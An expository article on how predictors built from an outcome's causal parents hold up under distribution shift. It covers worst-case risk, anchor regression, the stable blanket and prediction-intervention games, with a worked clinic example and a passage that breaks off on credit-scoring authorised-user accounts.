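# Worst-case risk of predictors built on a wrong set of causal parents

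## What is guaranteed to a predictor that uses exactly the causes of the outcome?

Regression models predict an outcome from other measured variables, called covariates. Such a model is usually accurate only while new data resemble the data used to fit it. If a hospital changes its patients, instruments or record-keeping, a covariate that used to track the outcome may stop doing so, and the predictions become less accurate. One remedy from causal theory is to predict the outcome only from its direct causes, because the relation between an outcome and its causes stays the same when other parts of the system change. The economist Trygve Haavelmo already understood this in 1943, according to Bühlmann's *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018).

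A predictor that uses the causes of the outcome has a mathematical guarantee on its error, but only if the list of causes is correct. Analysts are seldom certain that it is, so it matters what the guarantee covers and which assumptions it depends on.

### Causes, effects and interventions

Suppose a clinic wants to predict a score for lung damage, Y. For each patient it records how much the patient smokes, X, and how badly the patient coughs, Z. Smoking contributes to the damage, and the damage causes coughing. With every variable measured as a deviation from its average, and with made-up numbers, the system might be

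X = U,  Y = X + ε,  Z = Y + V,

where U, ε and V are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. These equations form a *structural causal model*: a set of equations, one per variable, that computes each variable from its direct causes and its own noise. The equals sign has a direction here. Smoking determines damage, whereas raising a patient's cough score does nothing to the lungs.

The variables that appear in the outcome's own equation are its *causal parents*. Lung damage has one, smoking, and the *causal coefficient* of smoking is the number that multiplies it in that equation, here 1. A variable that the outcome affects, directly or through others, is a *descendant*, and a direct descendant is a *child*. Cough is a child of lung damage, and spending on cough syrup would be a more remote descendant. A *hidden confounder* is an unmeasured variable that affects both the outcome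 and at least one predictor. Occupation would be one if working in a dusty trade damaged the lungs and also led people to smoke more, and the clinic did not ask about it. The three equations above have no hidden confounders, since their noise terms are independent.

An *intervention* changes the equation of one or more variables and leaves the other equations as they were. A tobacco tax changes the equation for X, which in turn affects Y and Z. A new questionnaire that adds 4 points to every cough score changes only the equation for Z. The questionnaire is a *shift intervention*, which adds an amount to a variable, and the effect passes on to that variable's descendants. An *environment* is a setting, such as a hospital or a period, that has its own distribution of the variables. Often nobody designed the differences between environments. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal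 inference using invariant prediction*, treat these differences as the result of interventions that are unknown and not precisely controlled.

To compare predictors, fix a set of test distributions, for instance all those that interventions on smoking and cough can produce. The *worst-case risk* of a predictor is its largest expected squared error over that set:

worst-case risk of f = sup over P of E_P[(Y − f(X, Z))²].

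The *minimax predictor* is the predictor with the smallest worst-case risk. Both the worst-case risk and the minimax predictor depend on the chosen set, so a predictor that is minimax over one set may do badly over another.

### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose Y = g(parents) + ε, where ε has mean zero and is independent of the parents, and suppose no intervention changes this equation or the distribution of ε. Then the predictor g(parents) has expected squared error Var(ε) under every intervention on the covariates.

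Because ε has mean zero and is independent of the parents, the average of Y at any given values of the parents is g(parents), so a regression of Y on its parents recovers g from enough training data. If someone intervenes on any of the covariates, the equation for Y still holds, so the prediction error is Y − g(parents) = ε whatever values the parents take, and its expected square is Var(ε). *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the result in this form. In the clinic example, the causal predictor is X, and its expected squared error is 1 among both heavy and light smokers and under any cough questionnaire.

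Only the fitting step needs the independence. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, make this visible by splitting the risk of an arbitrary predictor f under an intervention into three terms:

E[(g − f)²] + E[ε²] + 2E[ε(g − f)].

If f equals g, the first and third terms vanish and only the noise variance remains, even when a hidden confounder makes ε correlate with the parents. A known g is therefore safe to use in a confounded system, but a regression estimate of g is not, because the correlation biases the estimate.

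The additive form of the noise matters too. Suppose the damage is instead Y = X + Xε, so that outcomes scatter more among patients whose smoking is far from average. The best prediction from smoking is still X, but the expected squared error is now E[X²], which quadruples in a hospital where the variance of smoking is four times as large. The conditional distribution of Y given its parents still stays the same. An *invariant set* is a set of predictors for which the conditional distribution of the outcome given those predictors is the same in every environment. Bühlmann shows that the parents form an invariant set whenever Y's equation and the distribution of its noise stay the same. He calls the proof trivial, since the equation and the noise distribution determine the conditional distribution and neither depends on the environment. The best prediction function is therefore the same in every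 environment, but the size of its error can change with the mix of patients.

### Why the causal predictor is minimax

The causal predictor's error is constant, and under arbitrary interventions, no predictor that also uses the cough can do better everywhere. One such intervention replaces the equation for cough with noise unrelated to the patient. Cough scores then carry no information, and no predictor of Y can have an expected squared error below 1. Every predictor therefore has a worst-case risk of at least 1, and the causal predictor has exactly 1.

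Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a more general version that does not assume additive noise. For an invariant set S, they consider all test distributions in which Y given S has the same distribution as in training, subject to a technical condition on densities. Over that class, the conditional mean of Y given S has the smallest worst-case risk of any continuous function of all the covariates. The proof uses the same idea as before. For any test distribution Q in the class, they construct a second distribution, also in the class, that keeps the joint distribution of Y and S but draws the remaining covariates independently of both. Under this second distribution, the remaining covariates don't help predict Y, so no predictor has a smaller error than the conditional mean, whose error is the same as under Q. Therefore no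 predictor can have a smaller worst-case risk than the conditional mean.

The theorem holds for any invariant set, as Kühne and colleagues point out, but the class of test distributions it covers depends on the set. This class is especially broad for the parents, because they remain invariant under every intervention that leaves Y's own equation unchanged, whereas a set that contains a child of Y can lose its invariance when someone intervenes on that child. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified graph of skin cancer, in which the causes alone are invariant between two patient populations. If one symptom arises in the same way in both populations, the causes plus that symptom are also invariant and can predict better. If it arises differently, only the causes alone are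 guaranteed to be invariant.

The result holds under weaker conditions than arbitrary interventions. Christiansen and colleagues allow hidden variables that influence both the covariates and the outcome, and prove that the causal function is minimax if the set of interventions contains at least one that makes the covariates independent of those hidden variables. For linear predictors, they also show that the causal function is the only minimax solution if the interventions can make the covariates vary without bound in every direction. Shift interventions of unlimited size on all covariates meet this condition.

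### Why it usually loses on the training data

Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest squared error on the training distribution, so the causal coefficients can at best match that error. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) notes that the gap can be large. In the clinic, least squares on both covariates gives the predictor (X + Z)/2. Its error is (ε − V)/2, with an expected square of 0.5, half that of the causal predictor. The cough is informative because it reflects the part of the damage that smoking does not explain.

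The predictor that uses cough keeps its advantage under a tobacco tax, because the tax doesn't change the equations for damage and cough. It loses that advantage under the new questionnaire, which adds 4 points to every cough score. Each prediction then rises by 2, and the expected squared error becomes 0.5 + 2² = 4.5, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. The error grows without limit as the shift gets larger.

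Whether the worst-case guarantee justifies the lost accuracy depends on which interventions are plausible. A predictor that is minimax over a limited set of interventions does, by definition, at least as well as the causal function in the worst case over that set. Christiansen and colleagues show that the same predictor can do worse than the causal function when the test data come from interventions outside the set. The causal predictor can also do at least as well on average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a linear system in which the coefficient linking the outcome to its child varies at random between environments. If those coefficients average zero, the causal predictor's expected error, averaged over new environments, is no larger than that of least squares fitted to the pooled data. An average of zero would be odd if the outcome were lung damage and the child a cough, since lung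 damage presumably never suppresses coughing. For other averages, the result holds if the coefficients vary enough.

### What the guarantee rests on

An analyst who regresses an outcome on a chosen set of covariates and expects constant error relies on additive, independent noise and on all of the following:

- The set contains every parent of the outcome. Peters and colleagues give a small graph in which part of the direct causes, or an indirect cause in place of a direct one, may fail to be invariant.
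- The set contains no descendant of the outcome, or at least none that an intervention can reach.
- No hidden confounder links the outcome to the predictors in the set.
- Nobody changes the outcome's own equation. A new drug that slows lung damage would violate this even if smoking and coughing stayed the same.
- The class of functions that the analyst fits contains g. A straight line through a curved relation approximates it well only where most training patients lie, so its error changes when the mix of patients does.
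- The test points lie where the training data determine g, or the analyst has good reason to know how g continues beyond them.

On the last condition, Christiansen and colleagues explain that two models can agree on the entire training distribution and still have different causal functions outside its range. An assumption such as linearity, if true, determines which function is correct there. With finite data, the fitted function can also be inaccurate inside the range. In a nonlinear simulation by Kühne and colleagues, an opponent who could move the covariates pushed them towards regions where the fit was poor. This slightly increased the error of the parent-based predictor, but the increase shrank as the training sample grew.

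We can use training data to test whether a set is invariant across the observed environments, but not whether it will stay invariant in a new one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues doubt that anyone can say anything nontrivial about unseen environments without an assumption of that type. With only one environment, even less can be tested. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that a single distribution is not enough to test whether an equation that fits Y is the mechanism that produces it.

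### How the set of causes comes to be wrong

The analyst may mistakenly include an effect of the outcome or omit a true cause. Even if the analyst chooses exactly the right causes, the regression is still wrong if they overlook a hidden common cause of those variables and the outcome.

Some analysts get their list of causes from causal discovery algorithms, which infer a graph of causes and effects from data. Many of these algorithms assume *faithfulness*, which means that causally linked variables are also statistically dependent. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, describe how this assumption leads algorithms to miss true causes. If a treatment harms patients directly and helps them equally through a second pathway, the two effects cancel, the treatment and outcome show no association in the data, and the algorithm deletes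 a real link. With limited data, near-cancellation is enough to cause the same error. Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, found that neural discovery methods could not reliably tell existing links from absent ones, even in small graphs with fairly large samples.

Effects of the outcome can be included for a different reason. They predict well, and their relationship with the outcome may never have changed across the observed environments. Peters and colleagues observe that if all environments are identical and the variables are jointly Gaussian, every subset of the covariates looks invariant. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues tested a procedure that selects the most predictive set among those that pass an invariance test. In a simulation with 100 repetitions, it kept non-causal covariates in a large share of the runs whenever no training intervention had affected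 them. For example, a symptom that every hospital has so far recorded in the same way would pass such a test.

Hidden confounders are harder to exclude, since many discovery methods assume there are none. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) calls violations of that assumption inevitable because nobody can always observe every variable.

Experts who draw the graph by hand face similar problems. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* notes that the order of events is often uncertain, so an effect can be mistaken for a cause, and advises investigators to draw several graphs where experts disagree. *Reflection on modern methods*, a guide to building graphs with domain experts, warns that key confounders may be unknown or missing from the database. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* reviewed 72 graphs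 and found that 50 came with no stated justification for their arrows and 11 reported involving experts. A graph without justification may still be right, but readers can't check it. Even a good graph may not be enough. Of 67 graphs that researchers used to identify confounders, 19 led to analyses that did not fully adjust for the confounders in the graph, mostly because data were missing. Those studies aimed mainly to estimate effects, but a predictor built from the same records would lack the same variables.

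A plausible causal graph can be wrong even for a laboratory device. Kühne and colleagues used a light tunnel, a small apparatus with a controllable light source and several sensors, whose builders had published part of its causal graph. The natural reading of that graph implied that certain sensor readings are independent given the light source's settings. The data contradicted this in most training environments, and the researchers suspect a hidden common cause such as background lighting.

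## How fast does prediction error grow as the test data move away from the training data?

In the clinic example, a questionnaire that adds 4 points to every cough score raises the expected squared error of least squares from 0.5 to 4.5. One that adds 8 points raises it to 16.5. Doubling the shift quadruples the added error for every linear predictor in a linear system, whatever is wrong with its set of causes.

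### The growth law

Put all the variables of the system, including the outcome and any hidden variables, into one vector S. Under a shift intervention, a linear structural causal model is

S = BS + e + v.

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix B is the coefficient of variable j in the equation for variable i, and it is 0 if j is not a direct cause of i. The vector e contains the noise terms, which have mean 0, and v contains the amounts that the intervention adds to the equations. In the clinic, S = (X, Y, Z), e = (U, ε, V), and the first questionnaire is the shift v = (0, 0, 4).

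Solving for S gives S = (I − B)⁻¹(e + v), where I is the identity matrix. Each variable is therefore a weighted sum of noise terms and shifts. The residual of a linear predictor, which is the outcome minus the prediction, is a weighted sum of variables, so it has the same form. For a predictor with coefficients b,

residual = w(b)·(e + v),

where w(b) contains one weight for each variable. Now square the residual and take the average. The cross term vanishes, because the noise has mean 0 and is unrelated to the shift, and this leaves

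risk under v = baseline(b) + (w(b)·v)².

The baseline is the expected squared error without any shift. If the noise terms are independent, it is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. Rothenhäusler and colleagues derive the law as a step toward their main theorem about anchor regression.

The shift may also differ from patient to patient. If it is independent of the noise, the second term becomes the average of (w(b)·v)², so a random shift increases the error as much as a fixed shift of the same size. A questionnaire that adds 4 points for half the patients, chosen at random, and subtracts 4 for the rest also gives an error of 4.5. A fixed shift is easier to correct, however, because it moves every residual by the same amount. An analyst with a few outcomes from the new setting can estimate that amount and adjust the intercept.

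### Reading the weights off the graph

The matrix (I − B)⁻¹ equals I + B + B² + …, and the k-th power of B collects the directed paths that are k arrows long. The entry for variables i and j is therefore the total effect of j on i: multiply the coefficients along each directed path from j to i, then add up the paths. A variable's total effect on itself is 1 if the graph has no loops. The weight of variable k is

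w_k(b) = (total effect of k on Y) − Σ_j b_j × (total effect of k on covariate j).

A unit shift in k changes the outcome by the first term and the prediction by the second, and the weight is the difference between the two terms.

For a predictor b_X·X + b_Z·Z in the clinic, one more unit of smoking raises both damage and cough by 1, so the weight of smoking in the prediction error is 1 − b_X − b_Z. One unit added directly to the damage also raises the cough by 1, so its weight is 1 − b_Z. One point added to the cough score changes nothing else, so its weight is −b_Z.

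| Predictor | Smoking | Damage | Cough | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (causal) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (X + Z)/2 (least squares on both) | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0.5 |
| 2Z/3 (least squares on cough alone) | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 | 0.67 |

### What a wrong set of parents does to the weights

A shift leaves a predictor's error unchanged if and only if w(b)·v = 0. The causal coefficients β satisfy this condition for every shift in the covariates, provided that no covariate affects a hidden cause of the outcome.

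In a graph without loops, no other coefficients have this property. If some coefficients b differ from β, at least one covariate k with a wrong coefficient affects none of the other covariates with wrong coefficients. A unit shift in k then changes the residual by β_k − b_k, which is not zero.

All three ways of getting the causes wrong usually lead to wrong coefficients. An effect of the outcome has a causal coefficient of 0, but least squares usually gives it another value. An omitted cause in effect gets a coefficient of 0, although its causal coefficient is nonzero. A hidden confounder usually biases the fitted coefficients even if the covariates are the right ones. Each error therefore exposes the predictor to some shift, unless least squares happens to return the causal values.

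This exposure may not show up in the training data. Suppose patients at a second hospital smoke 2 units more and its questionnaire adds 1 point. Damage is then 2 units higher and the cough score 3 points higher, so the prediction 2Z/3 also rises by 2. The prediction errors have the same distribution in both hospitals, even though the predictor omits the cause and uses an effect. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove more generally that if a predictor's training errors are uncorrelated with the variables that mark the environments, the errors keep their distribution under shifts of any size along the directions in which those environments differed. This guarantee doesn't cover other directions, so the errors would shift at a third hospital that differed from the first only in its questionnaire.

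With the same predictor, two errors can cancel or reinforce each other, because the weighted shifts are added before squaring. A rise of 4 in smoking alone adds (4/3)² ≈ 1.8 to the risk, and so does a questionnaire that adds 2 points. If both happen, the effects cancel and the risk stays at 0.67. If smoking rises by 4 while the questionnaire subtracts 2 points, the added risk is (8/3)² ≈ 7.1, twice the sum of the separate effects. An analyst can't count on cancellation, since it requires the shifts to keep a particular ratio. A worst case over shifts of either sign includes the reinforcing combination.

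### The break-even shift

The *break-even shift* is the shift size at which a misspecified predictor becomes worse than the causal one. Let u be a direction in which only covariates move, and let t be the size of the shift along it. The causal predictor's risk stays at baseline(β), while the other predictor's risk is baseline(b) + t²(w(b)·u)². The two are equal at

t* = √(baseline(β) − baseline(b)) / |w(b)·u|.

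The numerator depends on how much accuracy the misspecified predictor gains without a shift, and the denominator is its exposure to the shift. If the exposure is zero, the predictor keeps its advantage however large the shift is. It has no advantage to begin with if it is no more accurate than the causal predictor without a shift. For least squares in the clinic, the break-even shift in the cough score is 1.4 points, less than one standard deviation of that score.

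A predictor can fit better when there is no shift and still break even at a smaller shift. Rothenhäusler and colleagues plot the risks of several predictors in a small system with a hidden confounder. Their equations give ordinary least squares a baseline of about 3.2 and a break-even shift of 2. A regression that first removes the differences between environments has a lower baseline of 3, but its larger exposure makes it break even at 1.4.

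If the shift also affects the outcome or its hidden causes, the causal predictor's error grows too. The denominator then becomes the square root of (w(b)·u)² − (w(β)·u)². When that difference is negative, the causal predictor's error grows faster than the other predictor's and may never become the smaller of the two. In the clinic, if something directly adds t units to every patient's lung damage, the causal predictor has a risk of 1 + t² and least squares has a risk of 0.5 + t²/4.

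Quadratic growth also makes large errors easier to detect. Kostin and colleagues study an analyst who has several candidate sets of covariates and a few labelled cases from the new setting. They show that the analyst can reliably pick the best candidate once the gaps in risk exceed roughly the logarithm of the number of candidates divided by the number of labelled cases. This result requires plenty of training data and some control over how far the covariates move. No algorithm can pick the best candidate reliably when the gaps are much smaller. Since the gaps eventually grow with the square of the shift, doubling the shift reduces the number of labelled cases the analyst needs to about a quarter.

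### Bounded and unbounded shifts

If shifts can have any size, every predictor with a non-zero weight in a possible direction has an infinite worst-case risk. A bound on the shifts makes it finite. Suppose a matrix M bounds the shifts, in the sense that the average of (a·v)² is at most a·Ma for every vector a. Then

worst-case risk = baseline(b) + w(b)·Mw(b).

The second term is a penalty on the weights, and an analyst who knows M and the weights can minimise the sum directly. One familiar case is independent measurement error of equal variance in each covariate, which affects neither the outcome nor the other covariates. Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that the penalty is then proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, as in ridge regression.

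Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, give the minimax coefficients in closed form for linear systems with shifted covariates:

b = β + (M + Σ)⁻¹c.

Here M bounds the total movement of the covariates, including movement that spreads from one covariate to another. Σ is the covariance matrix of the unshifted covariates, and c contains their covariances with the part of the outcome that the causal coefficients don't explain. With M = 0, this is ordinary least squares. As M grows in every direction, the correction shrinks to zero and the coefficients approach the causal ones.

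If the clinic expects cough scores to shift by at most 4 points, the formula gives the cough a coefficient of 1/18. The worst-case risk is then 0.94, compared with 1 for the causal predictor, so most of the benefit of using the cough is lost. The clinic can underestimate the shift somewhat, because this compromise does worse than the causal predictor only when the shift exceeds 5.8 points.

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, build the bound from the differences in means and variances between training environments, scaled up by a factor that the analyst chooses. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, show that this kind of result doesn't depend on a causal model, because the expected squared error of a linear predictor depends only on the averages of squares and products of the variables. They take two environments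 and allow any test distribution in which these averages stay within a bound: their mean over the two environments plus a multiple of the observed differences. The worst-case risk is then exactly the average training risk plus a quadratic penalty. This result assumes only that the averages are finite, but interpreting the limiting coefficients as causal requires further invariance conditions.

With no bound in any direction, only the causal coefficients have a finite worst-case risk. Christiansen and colleagues prove this for a broader class of interventions, including some that are not shifts. Let D² be the mean squared difference between the predictions of some function and those of the causal function, and let σ² be the variance of the outcome's error term, including hidden causes. Under any intervention on the covariates, the function's risk is at least

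D² + σ² − 2Dσ,

even if the correlation with the error term is as favourable as possible. The causal function's risk is σ². To do at least as well in the worst case, the other function must therefore satisfy D ≤ 2σ under every intervention. If both functions are linear, D² is at least the squared distance between their coefficients multiplied by the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of average products of the covariates. This eigenvalue measures how much the covariates vary in the direction where they vary least. If the interventions can make it as large as they like, the distance between the coefficients must be zero, so the causal function is the unique minimax solution among linear predictors.

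With several covariates, a single fixed shift can't make that eigenvalue arbitrarily large, because it moves the data in only one direction, but random shifts that spread the covariates in all directions can. The growth law gives the same conclusion for fixed shifts if the test set includes arbitrarily large shifts in every covariate direction.

### When a mechanism changes

A shift intervention leaves the matrix B alone, so the weights stay the same. A changed coefficient alters B and therefore the weights themselves. Suppose damage starts to affect coughing with a coefficient of 1 + d instead of 1. Each cough score then moves by dY, an amount that depends on how damaged the patient's lungs are, and the expected squared error of (X + Z)/2 becomes

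0.5 − 0.5d + 0.25d²·E[Y²].

The error still grows quadratically with the size of the change, but the spread of the outcome now multiplies that growth. A small increase in the coefficient even lowers the error, because the cough then reflects the damage more strongly. If the coefficient flips from 1 to −1, the error rises to 3.5, or to 6.5 if the variance of smoking is also four times as large. Before the flip, the variance of smoking did not affect the least-squares error.

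*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* reports a simulation of such changes in a linear system with one cause and one child of the outcome. Under the training mechanism, least squares had an average squared error of 2.86, compared with about 4 for the causal predictor. The researchers then changed how the child depended on the outcome, for example by reversing the sign of its coefficient or tripling its noise. The error of least squares rose to between 8.93 and 13.86 because it kept its old coefficients, while the causal predictor's error stayed at about 4. The child was still informative after each change, so a linear model refitted to the new data would have used it to beat the causal predictor.

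Sometimes the error depends on the spread of a variable that nobody observes. In an example from Christiansen and colleagues, a hidden confounder affects a covariate and the outcome, and the intervention replaces the covariate with a multiple of the confounder. The training data do not determine the confounder's scale, because a larger confounder with proportionally smaller coefficients would produce the same data. So for any coefficient other than the causal one, models that fit the training data perfectly can make the worst-case risk arbitrarily large, even when the multiple stays within fixed limits. The causal coefficient's error stays constant, although an analyst who knew the confounder's scale could find a better coefficient.

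## When does including an effect of the outcome help, and when does it harm?

An analyst may include an effect of the outcome on purpose, because effects are often the best predictors in the data. In the clinic, adding the cough score halves the causal predictor's error, and this has no downside if no one ever disturbs the score. The advantage is gone once a shift exceeds the break-even value of √2 points.

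### What an effect adds to the prediction

Predicting from smoking alone leaves an error of ε. The cough score contains ε plus noise V, since Z − X = ε + V. Because ε and V have equal variance, the best guess of ε is half of Z − X. Adding this guess to X gives (X + Z)/2, which is the least-squares predictor.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let Z = aY + V, and let σ² and v be the variances of ε and V. Least squares then gives the cough the coefficient b = aσ²/(a²σ² + v), its expected squared error is σ²v/(a²σ² + v), and a shift of t in the cough score adds b²t². The break-even shift works out to

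t* = √(a²σ² + v).

The break-even shift is the standard deviation of the cough score among patients who smoke equally. A more precise effect therefore predicts better when there is no shift, but a smaller shift is enough to cancel its benefit. If the noise variance of the cough score fell from 1 to 0.01, the error without a shift would fall from 0.5 to 0.01, and the break-even shift from 1.4 to 1.0. The questionnaire that adds 4 points would then cause an error of 15.7 instead of 4.5.

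Least squares gives the child less weight when the training data already contain some disturbance to it. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, analyse the clinic's system with a shift in the child that varies between training environments. If these shifts average zero and have variance s², least squares on the pooled data gives the child a coefficient of 1/(2 + s²), and the break-even shift becomes √(2(1 + s²)). With training shifts of about 4 points, the coefficient is 1/18 and the break-even shift is 5.8 points. The minimax predictor over shifts of up to 4 points has the same values. Pooling therefore protects the clinic against shifts up to about 1.4 times as large as those in its training data. Pfister and colleagues prove that, in linear systems, the coefficients of such unstable covariates reach zero only as the training interventions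 become infinitely strong.

### The stable blanket

Real records contain many effects of an outcome, and interventions may reach only some of them. Suppose the clinic also runs a treadmill test that measures breathlessness, B, which rises with lung damage and with body weight, W:

B = Y + W + N.

Here W and N have variance 1 and are independent of each other and of the other noise terms. The clinic always runs the test the same way, but it may replace the cough questionnaire. It also records what each patient spends on cough syrup, which depends on the cough.

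The *Markov blanket* of the outcome consists of its parents, its children and the children's other parents. Once we know these variables, no other covariate adds information about the outcome, so no other set predicts better within a single environment. In the clinic, the Markov blanket contains smoking, cough, breathlessness and body weight.

Body weight has no connection with lung damage, but it helps to interpret the treadmill test, because a heavy patient may be breathless with healthy lungs. A regression on smoking and breathlessness has an expected squared error of 2/3, and adding body weight lowers it to 1/2. Leaving weight out also exposes the predictor to shifts in weight. If patients at another hospital weigh t units more, the error of the regression without weight rises by t²/9, while the error of the regression with weight is unchanged.

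Kühne and colleagues describe as *forbidden descendants* the children that interventions reach directly, together with all descendants of those children. In the clinic these are the cough score and the spending on syrup. Nobody interferes with the spending itself, but it passes on part of any real change in coughing. (A questionnaire that changes only the recorded score might leave it alone, but the graph treats spending as an effect of that score.)

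Pfister and colleagues introduced the *stable blanket*, which is the Markov blanket after we delete the forbidden descendants from the graph. It contains the parents, the children that are not forbidden, and those children's other parents. In the clinic example, these are smoking, breathlessness and body weight. If interventions reach none of the covariates, the stable blanket equals the Markov blanket, and if they reach all of them, only the parents remain. These definitions assume that the analyst has measured every relevant variable, but *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) extends them to hidden variables and feedback loops.

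The expected squared errors in the clinic are as follows.

| Covariates in the regression | No shift | Cough shifted by 2 | Cough shifted by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking (parents) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoking, breathlessness, weight (stable blanket) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smoking, breathlessness, weight, cough (Markov blanket) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 2.11 |

The Markov blanket predicts better than the causal parents until the cough score shifts by 2.4 points, but it predicts worse than the stable blanket once the shift exceeds 1.2 points. An analyst who compares it only with the causal parents will overestimate how large a shift it can tolerate.

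### What theory guarantees for the stable blanket

Pfister and colleagues prove that the stable blanket has the smallest average error among all sets of covariates whose relation to the outcome stays the same across environments. A low average error still allows large errors in particular environments. Kühne and colleagues strengthen the result by proving that, in every environment, the stable-blanket predictor is at least as accurate as any other function of the covariates outside the forbidden descendants. The parents are among those covariates, so the stable-blanket predictor is never less accurate than one built on the parents.

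Once the forbidden descendants are excluded, the conditional distribution of the outcome given the remaining covariates is the same in every environment. The remaining covariates outside the stable blanket add no information about the outcome beyond what the blanket provides. The conditional mean given the stable blanket is therefore the best prediction from the remaining covariates in every environment. This proof does not require linearity or additive noise, and it also works for binary outcomes.

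Kühne and colleagues prove that using forbidden descendants cannot lower the worst-case risk further if the interventions can be strong enough. For every allowed environment, there must be another allowed one in which the stable blanket has the same distribution but the forbidden descendants add no information about the outcome beyond that in the other covariates. The clinic meets this condition if someone could replace all cough scores with random numbers. The proof then works as it did for the causal predictor under arbitrary interventions. The result also holds if the interventions only approach the condition as they grow stronger.

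Bounded shifts don't meet the condition. If a questionnaire can move the scores by at most 4 points, the cough remains informative under every allowed intervention. Without the treadmill test, the stable blanket contains only smoking, and the compromise predictor, which gives the cough a coefficient of 1/18, has a slightly smaller worst-case risk than the predictor that uses smoking alone. Discarding every disturbed effect is therefore too cautious when the analyst has a reliable bound on the disturbance.

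Even very strong interventions may leave useful information in a forbidden descendant. Kühne and colleagues give an example with three binary variables, which we can interpret in terms of medical testing. Half of the patients have an infection. A doctor chooses between an accurate test, which is always right, and a quick test, which is wrong with probability p = 0.1. The choice may depend on how ill the patient is, and it varies between hospitals.

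The choice of test is a disturbed child of the infection. The test result is a child of both the infection and the choice, so it is a forbidden descendant as well. The stable blanket is empty, and its predictor gives every patient a probability of 1/2, with an expected squared error of 0.25. An analyst who sees the result and knows which test produced it can do much better by trusting the accurate test completely and predicting a probability of 0.9 after a positive quick test and 0.1 after a negative one. The expected squared error is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 among patients who took the quick test and 0 among the rest, so the overall error never exceeds 0.09, however the doctors choose between the tests.

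This works because the interventions change only the choice between the tests, not the tests themselves, and the clinic records that choice. To exclude such cases, Kühne and colleagues require that no undisturbed child of the outcome lies downstream of a disturbed child. If this holds and interventions can turn all the disturbed children into independent noise, the stable blanket is worst-case optimal. For every graph that violates the requirement, they construct a linear system in which some other predictor beats the stable blanket in every environment. However, every graph also admits a system in which the stable blanket is optimal, so the graph alone can't determine whether another predictor would do better.

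### When people respond to the predictor

So far, the disturbances have not depended on the predictor, but a published predictor can cause them. Kühne and colleagues describe an insurer that sets car premiums using the number of safety features and the colour of the car. A driver who wants a lower premium can install safety features or choose another colour, but only the safety features make a claim less likely.

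They model this as a *prediction-intervention game*. A leader, here the insurer, commits to a predictor f. A follower observes f and chooses the intervention that best serves their own interests. The leader then wants the predictor that solves

minimise over f: the largest risk of f among the follower's best responses to f.

This differs from the worst-case risk because the follower may not want to make the predictions inaccurate. The worst-case risk is still an upper limit on the leader's loss, and the leader can calculate it without knowing what the follower wants.

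Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket is at least as good for the leader as the parents when facing either of two kinds of follower. The first is an adversary who tries to maximise the leader's error. The second wants a high or a low average prediction and may incur a cost for changing the covariates. Under any given intervention, the parent-based and stable-blanket predictors both have the same average as the outcome. Because the second follower cares only about that average and the cost, it responds to both predictors in the same way, and the stable blanket is at least as accurate under that response.

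With other followers, the parent-based predictor can have a lower error than the stable blanket. In one example, the follower sets a cause of the outcome to 0 or 1. At 1, an effect of the outcome determines the outcome exactly, and at 0, the effect gives no information about it. The parent-based predictor has an error of 0.25 at 0 and 0.22 at 1, while the stable blanket has an error of 0.25 at 0 and 0 at 1. A follower who wants the average squared prediction to be small chooses 1 against the parents but 0 against the stable blanket. The leader's error is therefore 0.22 with the parents and 0.25 with the stable blanket, although the stable blanket is at least as accurate at both settings. The example is artificial, but it shows that a more accurate predictor can lead the follower to choose a setting where the leader's error is higher.

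The game was also simulated with five covariates. The outcome has two parents, X1 and X2, and two children, X3 and X4. X5 is a child of X4. The follower can shift X1 and X4, while X3 is undisturbed. A neural network learns how to shift X1 and X4 within a fixed bound, either to maximise the leader's error or to lower the average prediction.

In the linear version, the parents and the stable blanket both keep a constant error, which the equations imply is 0.16 for the parents and 0.083 for the stable blanket. A regression on all five covariates has an error of 0.016 before any shift, because X4 is a precise measure of the outcome. If the follower lowers X4 by 1 for everyone, that error rises to about 0.35. It exceeds the stable blanket's error once the shift passes 0.45, and the parents' error once the shift passes 0.66.

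The ranking was the same in a nonlinear version with predictors fitted to 50,000 observations, but the stable blanket's error rose slightly as the bound grew. Only about a fifth of the rise between bounds of 0.25 and 1 came from imperfect fitting. The rest came from the follower moving the outcome towards values at which X3 is less informative. For example, X3 hardly responds to small changes in the outcome when the outcome is near −0.7. An undisturbed child can therefore become less useful for prediction when someone disturbs a cause, even though the best way to use it stays the same. More training data did not stabilise the predictor that used every covariate, which also did worst under large interventions in the light-tunnel experiment.

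### Borrowers who rent a credit history

A real example comes from consumer credit in the United States, where a credit card holder can name someone else as an authorised user, who may use the card without being liable for the debt. The account's full history then appears on the authorised user's credit record. A federal rule requires lenders to consider such accounts when the two people are married, but credit records generally don't show whether they are, so scoring models traditionally counted all authorised-user accounts.

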